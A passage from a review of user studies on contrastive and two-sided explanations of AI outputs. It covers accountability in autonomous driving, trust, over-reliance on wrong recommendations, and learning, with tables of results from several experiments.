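The group that read the "why not" captions, which are the contrastive ones, scored significantly higher than the "what" and "what if" groups. It also scored a little over half a standard deviation higher than the "why" group, but that difference was not significant. The contrast helped more with ten questions about which road user had broken a rule, where the "why not" group scored significantly higher than every other group (p = 0.007 against "why"). Omeiza, Webb and colleagues conclude from this experiment in *Towards Accountability* that explanations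 that give causes, especially contrastive ones, can improve accountability in autonomous driving.

However, the captions differed in more than the contrast. For near misses and collisions, the "why not" template emphatically stated the relevant road rule, while the "why" template only mentioned the offence. People who have repeatedly read the rules have an obvious advantage in saying who broke one.

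Scenarios with emergency vehicles are a fairer comparison because both templates called for a circumstance and a justification. The "why not" group still scored significantly higher there than the "why" group (p < 0.001). This is the best evidence in the study that the contrast itself helped, although Omeiza chose the foils and the captions were handwritten.

The "why" captions received significantly higher ratings than the "why not" captions, even though the "why not" group had the higher average quiz score. Across all participants, ratings did not correlate significantly with quiz scores. A developer relying only on ratings would probably have chosen the "why" captions.

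### Reliance on right and wrong outputs

Trust is easier to measure than appropriate reliance, but it can be a misleading measure. In Winikoff's study, people who read contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people who read full ones, by half a point on a five-point scale (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone). But trust among people who read no explanation fell between the two and didn't differ significantly from either. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. The contrastive explanations may therefore have helped mainly by avoiding the harm that full explanations did. Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so the study didn't test whether people would have kept the extra trust after a mistake.

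In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, 628 people chose exercises for fictional characters with help from a simulated AI that recommended the best exercise 71.4% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time if they saw a one-sided explanation, which gave only the reasons for the recommendation. With a contrastive explanation, they followed it 58% of the time if the foil was a predicted human choice, 54% if it was random and 59% if it was their own earlier answer. None of the contrastive versions significantly reduced over-reliance.

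The choice of foils may explain part of this null result. Whenever the AI was wrong, the predicted foil was also wrong and less tempting than the recommendation, so the comparison made a bad recommendation look better. Participants who answered first got an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than theirs, even when it wasn't. In earlier research, answering first had reduced over-reliance on one-sided explanations. The study's researchers suspect that directly rebutting people's answers cancelled this benefit.

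Language models present a similar problem. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Two other studies tried to prevent this by showing people arguments for and against the answer.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether difficult factual claims were true. Some saw GPT-3.5's verdict with an explanation, while others saw one argument for the claim and one against it.

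| Help given | Correct judgements when the one-sided explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |

Showing arguments for both sides greatly reduced over-reliance, but it also made people less accurate on the 78% of claims where the one-sided explanation was right. Given that percentage, the results for both sides imply an overall accuracy of about 69%, compared with the 74% that Si and colleagues measured for one-sided explanations. Arguments for both sides were also no better than the Wikipedia passages.

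Some of the model's arguments for the wrong side were easy to see through, such as one that cited proposals for future missions to refute the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune. Others were convincing because they included invented facts. People who saw both sides were also not told the model's verdict, and hiding it may have reduced over-reliance as much as adding the opposing argument did.

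Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, kept the model's answer visible. They gave high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems along with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 received a different kind of explanation or none.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
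|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they were shown arguments for and against. Palod and colleagues' figures show that people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with these two-sided arguments than without an explanation. The reasoning summary also did both, by smaller margins, although the paper describes two-sided arguments as the only condition that did. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the gap of 11 percentage points between one-sided and two-sided arguments gives a p-value of about 0.12 even if we treat the judgements as independent. The result is therefore promising but could be due to chance.

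Participants again preferred the less effective explanations. They said the one-sided arguments, which led them to accept wrong answers most often, helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 72.4% for the two-sided arguments.

### Skill without the AI

The clearest benefit of contrastive explanations is that they help people learn. In the exercise experiment, participants solved five problems without help, then 14 with either one of the explanations or no AI, and finally five more without help. Buçinca and colleagues adjusted the final scores for performance on the first five problems.

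| During the 14 problems | Later score without help |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% |
| Contrast with a predicted human choice | 47% |

Explanations that drew a contrast with a predicted choice beat one-sided explanations by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). The effect is modest, but it came from only 14 problems. The tests followed immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement lasts.

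These explanations did compare reasons. The program scored the recommended exercise and the foil on intensity, goals and preferences, then kept only the points on which they differed, including those where the foil was better. For example, one explanation was that resistance training might build more muscle than pilates, but pilates was better for flexibility. The one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including advantages that resistance training shares.

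Using a person's own answer as the foil did not significantly improve learning over the one-sided explanation (d = 0.16, interval −0.08 to 0.40). This may be partly because participants whose answer matched the AI's received a one-sided explanation, so the group saw fewer contrasts. Even so, the group's score was not significantly lower than the score for predicted foils.

Predicted foils helped participants more if they scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking. High scorers later got 52% of the problems right, compared with 42% for low scorers. How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

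### Easier, or more relevant?

The social-science argument for contrastive explanations is that they are easier to process and more relevant to what the person wants to know. How well a study tests these claims depends on who chose the foil and what the explanation compared.

| Study | Who chose the foil | What the explanation contained |
|---|---|---|
| Winikoff | The experimenter | Reasons for the action, without those it shared with the foil |
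| Omeiza | The experimenter | A reason for not taking the other action |
| Zehtabi and colleagues | The experimenters, through the complaint in each scenario | The gains and losses of switching to the alternative |
| Buçinca and colleagues | A model of human choices, chance or the participant | The differences between the reasons for each option |
| Si and colleagues | Nobody, since a claim is either true or false | Two separate arguments |
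| Palod and colleagues | Nobody, since an answer is either right or wrong | Two separate arguments |

None of these explanations merely showed a nearby input with a different output. The counterfactual explanations in the second study by Zehtabi and colleagues come closest, and they did no better than the contrastive ones in either task. The two language-model studies don't test contrast questions, because the reader compares arguments and no specific rival answer is involved.

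There is little evidence that contrastive explanations are easier to process. They are shorter, as Winikoff's count shows, but Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in how mentally demanding participants thought the task was. Zehtabi and colleagues found that people often wanted more detail.

The claim about relevance has better support, provided that the foil is one people might plausibly have in mind. People learned more from contrast with a likely human choice than from a one-sided explanation, but they scored only two points higher with random foils than with one-sided explanations. In the pancake scenario, contrast with a foil that few people would think of left out the reason they needed.

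A relevant explanation doesn't protect people from a system's mistakes. "Why P rather than Q?" assumes P, and an answer that explains why the AI made its recommendation rather than yours gives reasons for that recommendation even when it is wrong. The two-sided arguments may have reduced over-reliance because, unlike ordinary contrastive explanations, they put P itself in question.
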